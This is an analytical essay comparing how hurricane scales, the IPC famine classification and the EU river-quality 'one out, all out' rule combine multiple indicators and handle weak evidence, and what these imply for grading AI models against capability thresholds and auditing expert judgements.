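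Pressure may have been a better indicator to keep than wind, even though the original reason for using it as a substitute no longer applies. Zawislak (2022), in *What is the best predictor of landfalling hurricane damage?*, describes a study by Klotzbach and colleagues which found that central pressure predicts damage better than maximum wind does. Aircraft can also measure pressure more easily and reliably. However, few people know how much damage to expect from a hurricane with a pressure of 945 millibars.

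### What it lost

Water causes most deaths in US hurricanes. Bloemendaal and co-authors cite research that attributes 49% of deaths to storm surge, 27% to rainfall and only 8% to wind. In 2001, Tropical Storm Allison was too weak to be a hurricane, but its floods killed 23 people in Texas, according to National Geographic.

The old scale wouldn't have helped with Allison, because it didn't include rainfall. Its surge ranges could also be dangerously wrong. Someone who looked up Category 2 before Ike would have expected at most 2.6 meters of water, less than half of what arrived at the worst point. The Center got rid of a bad warning when it removed the surge column, but the most familiar number in a hurricane forecast now includes no warning about water. Many people still treat that number as a measure of the total danger.

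When Hurricane Florence approached in 2018, people tweeted that it was "only a category 2 storm", according to WorkBoat's *Hurricane Florence shows it's not all about wind speed*. Florence then dropped three feet of rain on southeastern North Carolina. After Hurricane Sally, also a Category 2, in 2020, several people told researchers that they usually evacuate only for Category 3 and above. Many said the rain had surprised them.

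The Center continued to forecast surge and flooding in its advisories, and in 2010 it was considering a separate storm-surge warning. But news of the change spread slowly. Several years later, the Associated Press had to correct a story that still linked surge to the categories.

### The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale

Bloemendaal and co-authors want hurricane categories to account for water again. Their Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale first rates wind, surge and rainfall separately, from 0 to 5. It keeps the existing wind thresholds. For surge, Category 1 starts at 0.75 meters and Category 5 at 4 meters, with the other thresholds spaced evenly between them. For rainfall, Category 5 starts at 750 millimeters. Bloemendaal and co-authors acknowledge that choosing such thresholds is subjective.

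Three rules then give the final category:

- It is never lower than the highest of the three ratings.
- It is one higher than the highest rating if at least two hazards share that rating and it is 3 or more.
- It is 6 if at least two hazards are rated 5, or if two are rated 4 and the third is rated 5.

Florence reached North Carolina with winds of 41 meters per second (Category 1), a surge of 3.35 meters (Category 4) and about 913 millimeters of rain (Category 5). Its final category on this scale is 5, the highest of the three ratings, compared with 1 on the wind scale. The final category doesn't rise to 6 because no other hazard is rated 5 and only one is rated 4.

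This is an any-one rule with an addition for storms that are dangerous in more than one way. European river assessors also let a single bad result decide a river's rating. The paper rejects adding the ratings because a storm rated 5, 0 and 0 would total 5, while a much milder one rated 2, 2 and 2 would total 6. Different hazard ratings can still produce the same final category. If Florence's rainfall had been a Category 4, two hazards would have shared the top rating, and the addition would still have made the storm a Category 5.

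The researchers applied the scale to 90 landfalls between 1996 and 2018. The category rose for 63 and stayed the same for 27. It couldn't fall, because the wind rating is unchanged and the final category can't be lower than the wind rating. Ike and Katrina both became Category 5.

Some of these increases come from lower surge thresholds, not just from counting surge again. Hurricane Rita's surge of 4.57 meters is a Category 5 on the new scale but would have been a Category 4 on the old one.

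As evidence that the new scale reflects severity, the paper reports that the scale puts 16 of the 20 costliest US storms of the period in Category 3 or higher. This is a weak test, because a scale that raises 70% of all ratings will give high ratings to many costly storms and to some that did little damage. A better test would also count the highly rated storms that did little damage.

One of the four exceptions was Hurricane Sandy, the fourth costliest storm, which was rated only Category 2. The researchers rated it where it came ashore, but most of the damage was about 150 kilometers farther north, around New York City. The surge there was above 4 meters, enough for Category 5. The researchers intend forecasters to give each place its own category, which would solve this problem.

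### Does the new scale make people evacuate?

Jennifer Collins, one of the new scale's developers, told Live Science (*'Now is the time'*) that people often use a hurricane's category to decide whether to leave. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, describes an online experiment on how 4,000 residents of US coastal states respond to the new scale.

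The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two scales, and to warnings with or without a graphic. Everyone read about the same ten hypothetical hurricanes, with the same figures for wind, surge and rain. The wind-scale group saw one category for each storm, while the other group saw the new scale's final category and a separate rating for each hazard. After each storm, participants named the main hazard and rated how likely they were to evacuate, from 1 to 5.

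| Average result | Wind scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard identified correctly, out of 10 storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, 4 storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate, 2 storms with the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |

People shown the new scale were much better at identifying the main hazard, but they still got most of the questions wrong. Their scores were low partly because the quiz accepted only one answer even when two hazards were equally severe. With more flexible marking, the average score for all participants doubled, and people shown the new scale still did better.

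The new scale raised people's intention to evacuate only slightly, by 0.2 points (95% interval 0.11 to 0.23) for the storms that the wind scale underrated most. The wind-scale group had read the same surge and rainfall figures and already scored 4.1, so there was little room for an increase. The effect might be larger among people who hear only the category.

For the two storms with the same category on both scales, the new scale lowered people's intention to evacuate by 0.4 points, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that an 8-foot surge sounds less alarming once it is labeled Category 2. If so, the new scale might prevent some unnecessary evacuations. But one of these storms was a Category 3 with winds of 120 mph, and people often decide to leave at Category 3. Mol and colleagues conclude that people make "more appropriate decisions" with the new scale, which seems too confident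 given that the scale made people less willing to evacuate for a storm like that.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the new final category from that of the three ratings beside it. People probably identified the hazards better because of the separate ratings, since a final category of 5 doesn't show whether wind or rain is the problem. A group that saw only the final category would have tested this. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do, so it's unclear how many more would actually leave.

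### The case for keeping a wind scale

The National Hurricane Center removed surge mainly because it depends on the coast a hurricane hits, while a hurricane has a maximum wind speed wherever it is. That reason also applies to the new scale. On its current web page, *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, the Center warns that the rating doesn't take surge, rainfall flooding or tornadoes into account.

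The Miami television station Local 10 makes a similar argument in *Hurricane categories are often misleading*. It points out that floods happen to the land and are not features of the hurricane, and says a "Category 1-5-2 label clarifies nothing". It would rather add the word "wind" to the existing categories. That change would be easy and sensible, but the claim about labels seems wrong, because people who saw separate ratings identified the main hazard nearly three times as often.

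The difficulty of forecasting surge is a stronger objection. A surge forecast depends on where and when the storm will land, and in 2018 the Center's average error in forecasting a storm's position was 44 kilometers at 12 hours ahead and 344 kilometers at five days. Bloemendaal and co-authors consider the forecasts good enough, but they rated past storms using measurements taken after landfall. A family that has to decide several days ahead would get a less reliable category than the ones in their paper.

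The Weather Network's *Study urges forecasters to adopt new hurricane intensity scale* adds that people might start to ignore Category 4 and 5 warnings if there were more of them. Popular Science's *Hurricane categories consider windspeed but ignore one of the deadliest effects* argues that forecasters should play down the category and talk more about the other dangers.

Forecasters could also keep the wind category and publish separate ratings for surge and rain, without combining the three into a final category. This would probably preserve much of the benefit seen in the experiment, and forecasters wouldn't have to decide how much rain is as bad as a given wind.

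### Checking a scale against past damage

An AI company could similarly base its categories on one indicator, such as METR's time horizon, and publish separate warnings about dangers the indicator doesn't cover. The rule would be simple, but people might take a low category to mean that a model is safe in every respect. Naming the category after what it measures, as Local 10 suggests for wind, would make that mistake less likely.

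Hurricane forecasters, however, have a large advantage over AI companies. They can measure wind directly, and after a storm they can measure high-water marks, count deaths, and add up the cost. The Center knew its surge ranges were wrong because it had measurements from Ike and Charley. Bloemendaal and co-authors could compare their categories with the damage from real storms.

A benchmark score is a less direct measurement than wind speed, and the harm that a capability threshold is meant to prevent may never have happened. No one can look up how many people died in AI-assisted pandemics for each category of model. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the company can't tell whether the model lacked the ability to cause one, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried to misuse it.

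## Famine classification: three thresholds and incomplete evidence

Analysts who classify famines often lack one of the measurements their scale requires, because many famines happen during wars, which keep survey teams out. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international standard for rating hunger, therefore grades the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the hunger.

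### Five phases without a formula

The IPC began in 2004 and is a partnership of 19 organizations. It places each area in one of five phases: minimal (1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) and famine (5). Governments and aid agencies use these ratings to direct about $6 billion in aid a year, according to Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2025) in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*.

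In each country, a group of analysts from the UN, charities and government institutions meets two to four times a year. They usually have survey results on several indicators, such as the variety of food households eat, how often they go hungry, and what they do to cope. Each indicator has its own thresholds for the phases, and they often point to different phases. For example, a family with nothing left to sell may look better on the coping indicator than one that is still selling its animals.

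The analysts discuss the indicators along with food prices, fighting and natural disasters until they agree on the share of people in each phase. The IPC calls this method convergence of evidence. They don't average the indicators or count how many reach a threshold. As a rule, an area gets the highest phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. If the analysts put 5% of people in Phase 4 and 17% in Phase 3 (invented figures), 22% are in Phase 3 or worse, so the area is in Phase 3.

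This lets analysts use local knowledge, such as whether eating wild plants in an area is normal for well-fed households or a sign of desperation. But the discussions are private, so outsiders can't see how much weight the analysts gave each indicator.

### Three thresholds for famine

The IPC is stricter about famine, which has an all-must-pass rule. Under the definition in an IPC (2025) fact sheet, an area must reach three thresholds:

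- At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day.

The death-rate threshold for famine is two deaths per 10,000 people a day, or 200 deaths a day in a city of one million. According to an IPC presentation, the deaths must come from starvation or from hunger and disease together. UN News (2024) gives a separate threshold for children of four deaths per 10,000.

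A household can therefore be starving in an area that isn't in famine. The IPC calls the household's condition Catastrophe and uses Famine only for areas. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* counts Gaza in 2025 as only the fifth famine classification since 2004.

Children usually become malnourished before they die, so thousands of people may die before analysts can prove that an area has reached the third threshold, mortality. The IPC therefore puts an area in Phase 5 on either of two grades of evidence. Famine *with solid evidence* means that direct evidence shows the area has reached all three thresholds. Famine *with reasonable evidence* means that the evidence shows it has reached two, and analysts infer the third from other information.

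An earlier label, "Famine Likely", served a similar purpose. The Hans India's *New global benchmark for famine declarations* explains that the IPC wanted the label to prompt quick action on minimally adequate evidence while calling for more evidence.

### Gaza in August 2025

When analysts find a possible famine or can't agree on whether there is one, the IPC calls in its Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside experts. On August 22, 2025, the committee concluded that there was famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City (IPC Famine Review Committee, 2025). The original analysts had rated hunger there as "at least" Phase 4 because they couldn't reach a conclusion about deaths.

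| Threshold | Evidence for Gaza Governorate | How the committee got it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme lack of food, 20% of households | 36% reported very severe hunger | Telephone survey |
| Acute malnutrition, 30% of children by weight for height or 15% by arm circumference | Above 15% by arm circumference | Screening at clinics and aid programs |
| Deaths, 2 per 10,000 people a day | No survey of the most recent six weeks | Inference |

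Farther south, in Deir al-Balah, 33% of households reported very severe hunger, but only 9% of children were malnourished as measured by arm circumference. The committee left the governorate in Phase 4 but projected famine there within weeks.

The committee did not classify North Gaza. The telephone survey had reached only 94 households there, and there were no usable figures on malnutrition. The committee thought conditions were similar to those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it called for a full assessment instead of assigning a category. That is more honest than a low rating based on missing data, although it leaves what may have been the worst-affected area off the list of areas in famine.

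### Arm circumference in place of weight for height

The IPC prefers to measure malnutrition by comparing children's weight with their height. Nobody had done such a survey in Gaza during the war, so the committee used upper-arm circumference, as in all its Gaza reviews since October 2023. The threshold for arm circumference is lower because this measure usually identifies fewer children as malnourished.

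A malnutrition rate of 15% by arm circumference doesn't by itself separate Phase 5 from Phase 4. Analysts also have to consider the causes of malnutrition and how rates by arm circumference relate locally to rates by weight for height. The committee relied on a 2019 study of surveys in the Middle East, in which the median rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm circumference. At that ratio, 15% by arm circumference would correspond to 28.5% by weight for height, close to the usual 30% threshold.

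Israel disputed this. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli agency that coordinates aid deliveries to Gaza, argue in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025) that the true ratio in the region is about 1.3. The threshold for arm circumference would then be 30 ÷ 1.3, or about 23%.

The same surveys could produce both ratios. In an invented example, three surveys find malnutrition rates of 4%, 6% and 20% by weight for height, and 3%, 3% and 16% by arm circumference. The medians are 6% and 3%, a ratio of 2, but the ratios within the surveys are 1.33, 2 and 1.25, with a median of 1.33. The ratio within surveys seems more relevant for setting a threshold, especially in surveys with a lot of malnutrition.

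Israel's foreign ministry also accused the IPC of having "twisted its own rules". In *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*, Thomas quotes Alex de Waal, head of the World Peace Foundation, who said that the thresholds had not changed and that using arm circumference was standard practice when better data were missing. De Waal seems to be right about the rules, but that doesn't settle whether 15% was the correct equivalent in Gaza.

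### Disputed data

The children in the screenings were not a random sample. Many were in feeding programs and had received supplements, so the committee thought its figures probably understated malnutrition. COGAT and the ministry emphasize that much of the data came from people in hospitals and feeding programs, who may not resemble the general population. If sick children are more likely to visit a clinic, the figures could be too high. Only a population survey could show which bias was larger.

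The two sides also disagreed about which figures to use. The committee's report included an annex with July results for about 7,500 children. According to COGAT and the ministry, the full July data covered more than 15,700 children and gave a rate of 12.2%, below the threshold. By their account, the IPC replied on August 30 that the committee had used a larger dataset, received on August 12, rather than the one in the annex. They allege that this larger dataset included samples previously rejected for poor quality, with the date of the largest one changed.

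Israel is a party to the war and has an interest in the result, so these allegations need independent checking. But if the annex did contain different data from those used for the rating, readers couldn't reproduce the committee's result, whether or not it was correct.

COGAT and the ministry point out that the second of two hunger surveys found very severe hunger in only 12% of households, and they accuse the committee of choosing the higher figure. The average of the two surveys, weighted by the number of households interviewed in the governorate, is about 26%, which is still above the threshold. The committee recommended checking that organizations use consistent Arabic translations of the hunger questions, so wording may explain some of the gap.

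Israel also cited falling food prices and rising deliveries in late July and August. The committee accepted that August deliveries might meet the minimum need of 62,000 tonnes a month. It thought that amount wouldn't reverse the effects of many months of shortage, because people who have lost a lot of weight need more than a normal diet to recover.

### Inferring the deaths

By August 15, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition since early 2024, and the recent average was six a day. In a population of 2.1 million, the famine threshold would be 420 deaths a day. COGAT and the ministry calculate that famine in Gaza City alone would mean 100 to 200 deaths a day. Even if all six daily deaths occurred in the city, the official count would have to miss 94% of deaths for the true number to reach 100.

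The IPC Famine Review Committee gave good reasons to expect a large undercount of deaths from hunger. People were dying at home, and doctors might record a wound as the cause of death when malnutrition had prevented it from healing. An earlier household survey had found a total death rate about double the official one. But that survey ended in January 2025, and the committee thought unreported violent deaths were a large part of the gap, so the survey doesn't establish that the official count was missing more than nine in ten deaths from hunger.

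The committee's main argument was that malnutrition was rising quickly among people with little clean water or medical care, and that this combination had led to very high death rates in past famines. The argument is plausible, but it makes the finding on deaths depend heavily on the finding on malnutrition. If the malnutrition figures were too high, the inferred death rate probably was too.

Requiring all three tests to pass protects less against false alarms when one result depends on the other two. Suppose each test wrongly passes 10% of cases. If the first two tests are independent but the third always passes when they both do, false alarms are ten times as common as with three independent tests.

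The evidence that deaths had reached the threshold therefore seems considerably weaker than the evidence of extreme hunger. The words "with reasonable evidence" are meant to convey this difference. They don't mean the hunger was less serious. The original analysts had already put the area in at least Phase 4, a classification Israel also disputes.

COGAT and the ministry claim that the committee had decided on famine in advance and that some of its members were politically biased. The committee's earlier decisions are evidence against the first claim. In May 2024, it reviewed another organization's analysis of northern Gaza, found that the evidence did not converge, and made no determination (World Peace Foundation, 2024). The August 2025 review was its fifth of Gaza and the first to find famine. But five decisions about one place are too few to show whether experts lean in one direction.

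### Nearly 10,000 expert judgements

In 2021, the IPC asked a team of researchers to evaluate its system, according to the University of Illinois College of ACES. The team interviewed 21 people who knew the IPC well, and a common worry was that analysts exaggerate hunger to attract funding. The resulting study, published in *Nature Food*, found that analysts understate hunger instead.

Lentz and colleagues collected 9,394 area ratings from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They looked for bunching, an unusually high number of results just to one side of a threshold. Economists use the same method to find taxpayers who report incomes just below the level where a higher tax rate begins.

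An area moves from "stressed" to "crisis" when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse, which signals an urgent need for aid. Analysts usually round to the nearest 5%, so an area just below the threshold is recorded at 15%. The team fitted a smooth curve to the number of areas at each percentage to estimate what those numbers would be if the threshold had no effect.

There were 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%. The number at 20% was close to the prediction. Analysts seem to have held back from declaring a crisis. If they had wanted to attract money, there would have been more areas than predicted at 20% or just above it.

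Lentz and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their manuscript that 46% of Phase 2 locations should probably be in Phase 3 or higher. The 46% is the excess over the *expected* number of areas at 15%. If the curve predicts 100 areas and there are 146, the 46 extra areas are about 32% of those rated at 15%, and a smaller share of all areas in Phase 2.

### What a simple average would have found

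For 1,849 of the ratings, from 15 countries, the team had the indicators the analysts used. It converted each indicator into a percentage of people in Phase 3 or worse and took the unweighted average. It then used only the worst indicator, which amounts to a rule that any one indicator is enough to raise the rating.

Suppose four indicators put 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of an area's million people in Phase 3 or worse. The average is 25%, or 250,000 people, and the worst indicator gives 400,000. If the analysts settle on 15%, they count 150,000 people, 100,000 fewer than the average, and do not classify the area as in crisis.

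| Method | People in Phase 3 or worse | Compared with the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' judgement | 226.9 million | |
| Average of the indicators | 293.1 million | 29% more |
| Worst indicator | 488.2 million | 115% more |

Compared with the average, the analysts missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Only about 6.5% of this undercount came from bunching at the threshold. The rest came from estimates that were too low across the whole range, so moving or removing the threshold would not have fixed most of the undercount.

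The analysts undercounted more often than they overcounted in 14 of the 15 countries. If both errors were equally likely and the countries were independent, this would happen in 14 or more countries about once in 2,000 times.

The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. As the indicators spread apart, estimates below the average fell further below it, while estimates above the average moved closer to it. If disagreement only made the task harder, we would expect larger errors in both directions. Lentz and colleagues suggest that analysts may be afraid of raising false alarms, particularly because donors already suspect them of exaggerating.

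### How far to trust the average

Nobody knows how many people were in Phase 3, so "undercount" here means a number lower than the average of the indicators. The IPC trains analysts not to take a simple average, because some indicators are misleading in some places. The team recalculated the average leaving out one indicator at a time, and it was still higher than the analysts' estimates. But this test doesn't rule out that the analysts were right to discount a different indicator in each place.

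Analysts may also lower their estimates when they expect aid to arrive. The team could check this only in Afghanistan and found weak evidence for it. It is also hard to check against later events, because aid may prevent the crisis that analysts predicted.

I find the evidence for excessive caution persuasive, mainly because the bunching test also supports it and doesn't depend on the average. But this evidence applies to the line between stressed and crisis. The team found no undercount for Phase 4 and above, and its sample contained only one famine. The study therefore can't show whether the committee was too cautious or too quick in Gaza.

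### Grading evidence and auditing experts in AI

AI companies could grade their evidence similarly. A model would be "High, solid evidence" if it had reached every required threshold in direct tests, and "High, reasonable evidence" if evaluators had to infer one of them. OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex would need a weaker grade, because OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out High. If nobody had run the necessary tests, the model would be "not classified", as North Gaza was, and its developer would still have to choose safeguards in the meantime.

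The Gaza dispute suggests two conditions for the middle grade. The company should publish the data it used, and it should base the inference on something other than the tests the model has already passed. If evaluators infer that a model could carry out a long attack because it finds software flaws well, they are counting one result twice. Real use or a supervised trial would be better evidence.

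Companies should also check their experts' judgements against the indicators. For each model, they could record every score, the category given by a simple fixed rule, the experts' category, and the reason for any difference. Lentz and colleagues recommend that IPC analysts explain large departures from their indicators. The record should also include experts' first answers, because follow-up can be selective. In its staff survey, Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers suggested higher risk.

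An AI company doesn't have thousands of ratings to check for bunching, but a small audit could detect a strong bias. Suppose experts depart from the fixed rule on five models and choose the lower category every time. If higher and lower were equally likely, this would happen 1 time in 32. With eight models, it would happen 1 time in 256. These odds overstate the evidence somewhat, because the experts may have one good reason for several of the departures.

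IPC analysts seem to have leaned toward lower ratings, though many people expected them to exaggerate. A company's own staff have a more obvious reason to choose a lower category, because a higher one can delay a release. An auditor should look most closely at models that the experts placed just below a threshold when the tests disagreed.

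## River quality in Europe: the worst indicator decides

Unlike famine analysts, European river assessors have little room to weigh one indicator against another. Under the EU's Water Framework Directive, a law from 2000, a river takes the class of its worst result. People in the field call this rule "one out, all out". It is simple to apply, but an extra measurement can lower a river's class and never raise it.

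### What counts

The Directive divides rivers, lakes and coastal waters into units called water bodies, and each gets one of five ecological classes: high, good, moderate, poor or bad. The line between good and moderate matters most. Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues (2015) explain in *Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* that every water body was supposed to be good by 2015, and that governments must restore any that fall short.

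For rivers, the Directive's *Annex V* (2020) lists three biological elements: water plants and algae, small animals that live on the river bed, and fish. Assessors compare each with what they would expect in an undisturbed river of the same type, which gives a ratio between 0 (bad) and 1 (high) (van de Bund and Solimini, 2007, *Ecological Quality Ratios for Ecological Quality Assessment in Inland and Marine Waters*). For example, if a river scores 35 on a fish index and an undisturbed one would score 50 (invented figures), its ratio is 0.7.

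The worst result determines a river's status at several levels. According to the Directive's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a river's overall status is the poorer of its ecological status and its chemical status. *Uncertainty of chemical status in surface waters* explains that chemical status is either good or below good, and that one substance over its limit puts a river below good. Ecological status is the lower of the biological result and the result for general water conditions, such as oxygen and nutrients.

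The Directive doesn't specify how to combine the results for plants, invertebrates and fish. Official guidance from 2005 extended the worst-result rule to them as a precaution. Damage to one part of an ecosystem suggests that something is wrong with the whole, and a healthy fish population doesn't make up for a dead river bed.

A river is rated good only if it passes on every element, so failing one element is enough to fail the river. On an AI capability scale, the high category is the alarming one. A river's worst element therefore corresponds to the benchmark on which a model looks most dangerous, and wrongly failing a clean river corresponds to putting a harmless model in the high category.

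### More elements, more false failures

British regulators usually want to be 95% confident before they fail a water body. If its true condition is exactly on the line between good and moderate, a test of one element still has a 5% chance of failing it by accident. Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, a report for England's Environment Agency, gives the risk of accidental failure for up to five elements with independent errors.

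| Elements measured | Risk of wrongly failing a borderline water body |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |

The risk grows with the number of indicators. Borja (2014) mentions that Europe has selected 56 indicators for the state of its seas. If assessors applied the worst-indicator rule to all 56, and each indicator had an independent 5% chance of failing by mistake, a sea exactly at the threshold would fail 94% of the time.

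The way assessors count elements also affects the risk. The Directive treats larger water plants and the algae that grow on surfaces as one element, but Poland assesses them separately. A Polish lake therefore has five elements instead of four, which by Ellis's figures raises the risk for a borderline lake from 18.5% to 22.6% with no change in the water.

These are worst cases, because they assume the water body is exactly on the line for every element. Ellis doubts that many are.

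### How much correlation helps

If errors tend to occur together, the risk grows more slowly. Suppose the errors on five elements follow a bell curve and every pair has an illustrative correlation of 0.5. The risk is then 16.6% instead of 22.6%. If the errors always occur together, it stays at 5%.

Ellis's figures for five British lakes show how much this could matter. He calculated the confidence that a lake reached a class in two ways. The first uses only the confidence for the worst element, which is correct if the elements' errors are perfectly correlated. The second multiplies the confidences for all the elements, which is correct if the errors are independent. If the errors are partly correlated, the answer should be between the two.

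| Lake | Class in question | Worst element alone | All elements multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassenthwaite Lake | Good or better | 55.0% | 37.2% |
| Sunbiggin Tarn | Moderate or better | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| Rollesby Broad | Moderate or better | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Llyn Rhos-ddu | Moderate or better | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Llyn Helyg | Good or better | 20.0% | 19.0% |

The two methods put every lake in the same class, and they differ by more than a few points only at Bassenthwaite. Correlation matters a lot when several elements are in doubt, but hardly at all when one is clearly the worst, since that element decides the result. Some of the inputs were estimates, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

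*Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013), which used both simulated and real data, found that adding elements was especially problematic when they all responded to the same pressure, such as fertilizer running off farmland. Two such elements can still have independent measurement errors, perhaps because different people collect the samples. The second element then adds the full extra risk of a false failure but very little new information. The study found the rule acceptable when the elements reflected different pressures and the measurements were fairly precise.

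### Ten Polish lakes

Moe and colleagues tested the rule on ten lakes in central Poland, using five biological elements. They added random error to the measured value of each element 10,000 times and reclassified each lake each time. They did this for the worst-element rule, the same rule without invertebrates (the element they trusted least), a plain average, and an average that gave invertebrates less weight.

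The rules did not differ significantly in their total number of errors, but they tended to err in different directions. The worst-element rule put lakes in too low a class more often than the averages did, while the plain average more often put them in too high a class. When the researchers doubled and tripled the measurement error, mistakes became more common under the worst-element rule but not significantly more common under the averages.

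Random errors partly cancel out in an average. But under the worst-element rule, one unlucky result is enough to lower the class, and a lucky result on another element can't raise it.

Moe and colleagues' simulation tested how stable each rule is, not which rule classifies the lakes correctly. For each rule, they counted as "correct" the class it gave with the original measurements, so a rule could be stable and still consistently rate the lakes too highly.

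Polish monitoring data also show where the doubtful ratings are. *The problem of water body status misclassification* estimates the probability that each rating is wrong. The table gives the share of ratings that were more likely wrong than right.

| Region | Rated good | Rated moderate | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolnośląskie | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Pomorskie | 23.1% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Lubelskie | 52% | 4.2% | 0% |

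Good ratings are by far the least reliable, probably because a good rating requires every element to be good, while a single clear failure can support a poor one. On an AI scale where any one test can put a model in a higher category, the equivalent would be a low category, which is correct only if none of the tests has missed anything.

### Progress that doesn't show

Suppose four of a river's five elements are rated poor and the fifth is rated good. The authorities clean up the sewage, and three of the four recover to good. The fish element remains poor because a dam keeps fish from reaching the river. Under the worst-element rule, the river as a whole is still rated poor.

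An average would show the improvement, but it would also rate the river as good when it has hardly any fish. On the scale Moe and colleagues use, from 1 (high) to 5 (bad), the river's mean goes from 3.6 (poor) to 2.4 (good).

In *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems*, Doorn, Edvardsson Björnberg and Hansson (2026) argue that people pursue a goal more effectively when they can see their progress. They tested the Directive's goals against six criteria and found deficiencies on all of them. By their standard, a class that stays at "poor" while three elements recover gives bad feedback, and it could make further spending hard to justify to voters.

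Under this rule, authorities can also get better ratings by measuring less, because they can base a river's chemical status on only the listed substances they have measured. A country that tests for a few pollutants may therefore report cleaner rivers than a neighbor that tests for all of them. *How bad is bad water?*, published in the Polish water magazine Wodne Sprawy, describes a proposal to classify chemical status only when all the required results are available. The magazine expects this to leave more rivers unclassified, but the remaining ratings would be easier to compare.

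The list of pollutants is also growing. A revised EU law that came into force in May 2026 adds some long-lasting "forever chemicals", pesticides and medicines, according to WAM's *New legislation enters into force to strengthen protection of water in EU* (2026). A river that already contains one of them could fail without getting any dirtier. In *EU Parliament backs new water pollution rules* (2026), the European Environmental Bureau complains that governments don't have to comply fully until 2039, with possible extensions to 2045. That seems a very long time to leave known pollution in place, although some delay is reasonable when a new test immediately changes the result.

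### Why British officials kept the rule

In January 2007, a group of Environment Agency officials met Ellis to choose between the worst-element rule and a method that pools the evidence. Pooling converts the confidence for each element into a *z*-score, which measures distance from the middle of a bell curve, and combines the *m* scores as

*z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ) ÷ √*m*

In Ellis's example, four elements give 51%, 85%, 92% and 90% confidence that a lake is moderate or better. Pooling them gives 97%, higher than any of the four, as should happen when independent pieces of evidence all bear on one question.

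But the elements may respond to different pressures. Pooling moved two of the five British lakes, Rollesby Broad and Llyn Rhos-ddu, from moderate to good, although at least one element in each gave no support for a good rating. These results persuaded Geoff Phillips, who led the agency's work on lakes, to prefer the worst-element rule. He expected phosphorus pollution to affect different elements in different lakes, perhaps the algae in one and the plants in another. Pooling could hide the one element that showed the pollution. The group agreed, because in practice the elements nearly always reflect somewhat different pressures.

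Moe and colleagues recommend considering alternatives to the rule, but they admit that each has problems. An average may fail to protect the most sensitive element. Weights need justifying, and someone could choose them to get a particular result. In one Polish lake with ratings from high to poor, giving invertebrates less weight moved the average from moderate to good. The 2005 guidance allows assessors to leave out a very uncertain element, but that element may be the one that is degraded. Authorities may also eventually stop monitoring an element that is always left out.

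Another option is to keep the rule but demand stronger evidence from each element. To be 95% confident about a water body with *m* elements, assessors would test each at a confidence of 0.95^(1/*m*), which is about 99% for five elements. Tony Warn, one of the officials, objected that anybody could then add "lots of pristine clean quality elements" to weaken the test on the one that was failing.

Ellis saw this as a real danger. He suggested choosing two or three elements carefully, requiring 95% confidence on each, and accepting an overall risk of 10 or 15% for borderline cases. The group also agreed that assessors must choose the method before they see the data.

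### Blood pressure and endangered species

Other official scales use the worst-result rule without this trouble, because their lists of indicators rarely change. The 2017 guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association classifies blood pressure by two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats and the pressure between beats. If the two numbers fall in different categories, the higher category applies. Someone with 118 over 92 has a normal first number but is diagnosed with stage 2 hypertension because the second is in that range. Under the guideline, doctors should also average at least two readings taken on at least two occasions, which reduces the error in each number before the worse one determines the category.

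The International Union for Conservation of Nature has five criteria for its Red List of threatened species, including steep decline, small range and very small population. A species gets the highest threat category it meets under any of them. A fish that still numbers in the millions can be Critically Endangered if it has declined by 90% within three generations, and a plant that has never declined can qualify because few individuals exist. Averaging all five criteria would make little sense because no single criterion would suit both species. Assessors check each species against every criterion for which they have data, and can list it as Data Deficient if they know too little.

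### When an AI company adds benchmarks

AI companies change their tests far more often than doctors change the definition of blood pressure. Under an any-one rule with fixed thresholds, adding a benchmark can raise a model's category but never lower it, and retiring one can lower the category but never raise it. A model could therefore change category because the test list changed, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

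If each benchmark has a 10% error rate, as in the earlier arithmetic, going from three independent benchmarks to ten raises the share of harmless models wrongly placed in the high category from 27.1% to 65%. To keep that share at 27.1%, the company would have to raise the thresholds until only about 3.1% of harmless models exceeded each one.

Warn's objection applies in a new form to raising thresholds. A company could add several benchmarks that no current model can pass, then raise all the thresholds to compensate for the longer list. The one test on which its model looked dangerous would then be less likely to block a release. So when a company raises thresholds to account for the number of tests, it should count only those that could plausibly detect the danger, and an outsider should check that they can.

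A simpler approach, which would also suit a capability index, is to freeze the list of tests for a set period, then classify the same models under the old and new lists. The company should also require a result on every test and leave a model unclassified if one is missing, as the famine experts did with North Gaza. Otherwise the company, like a water authority, has a reason to leave out an unfavourable result.

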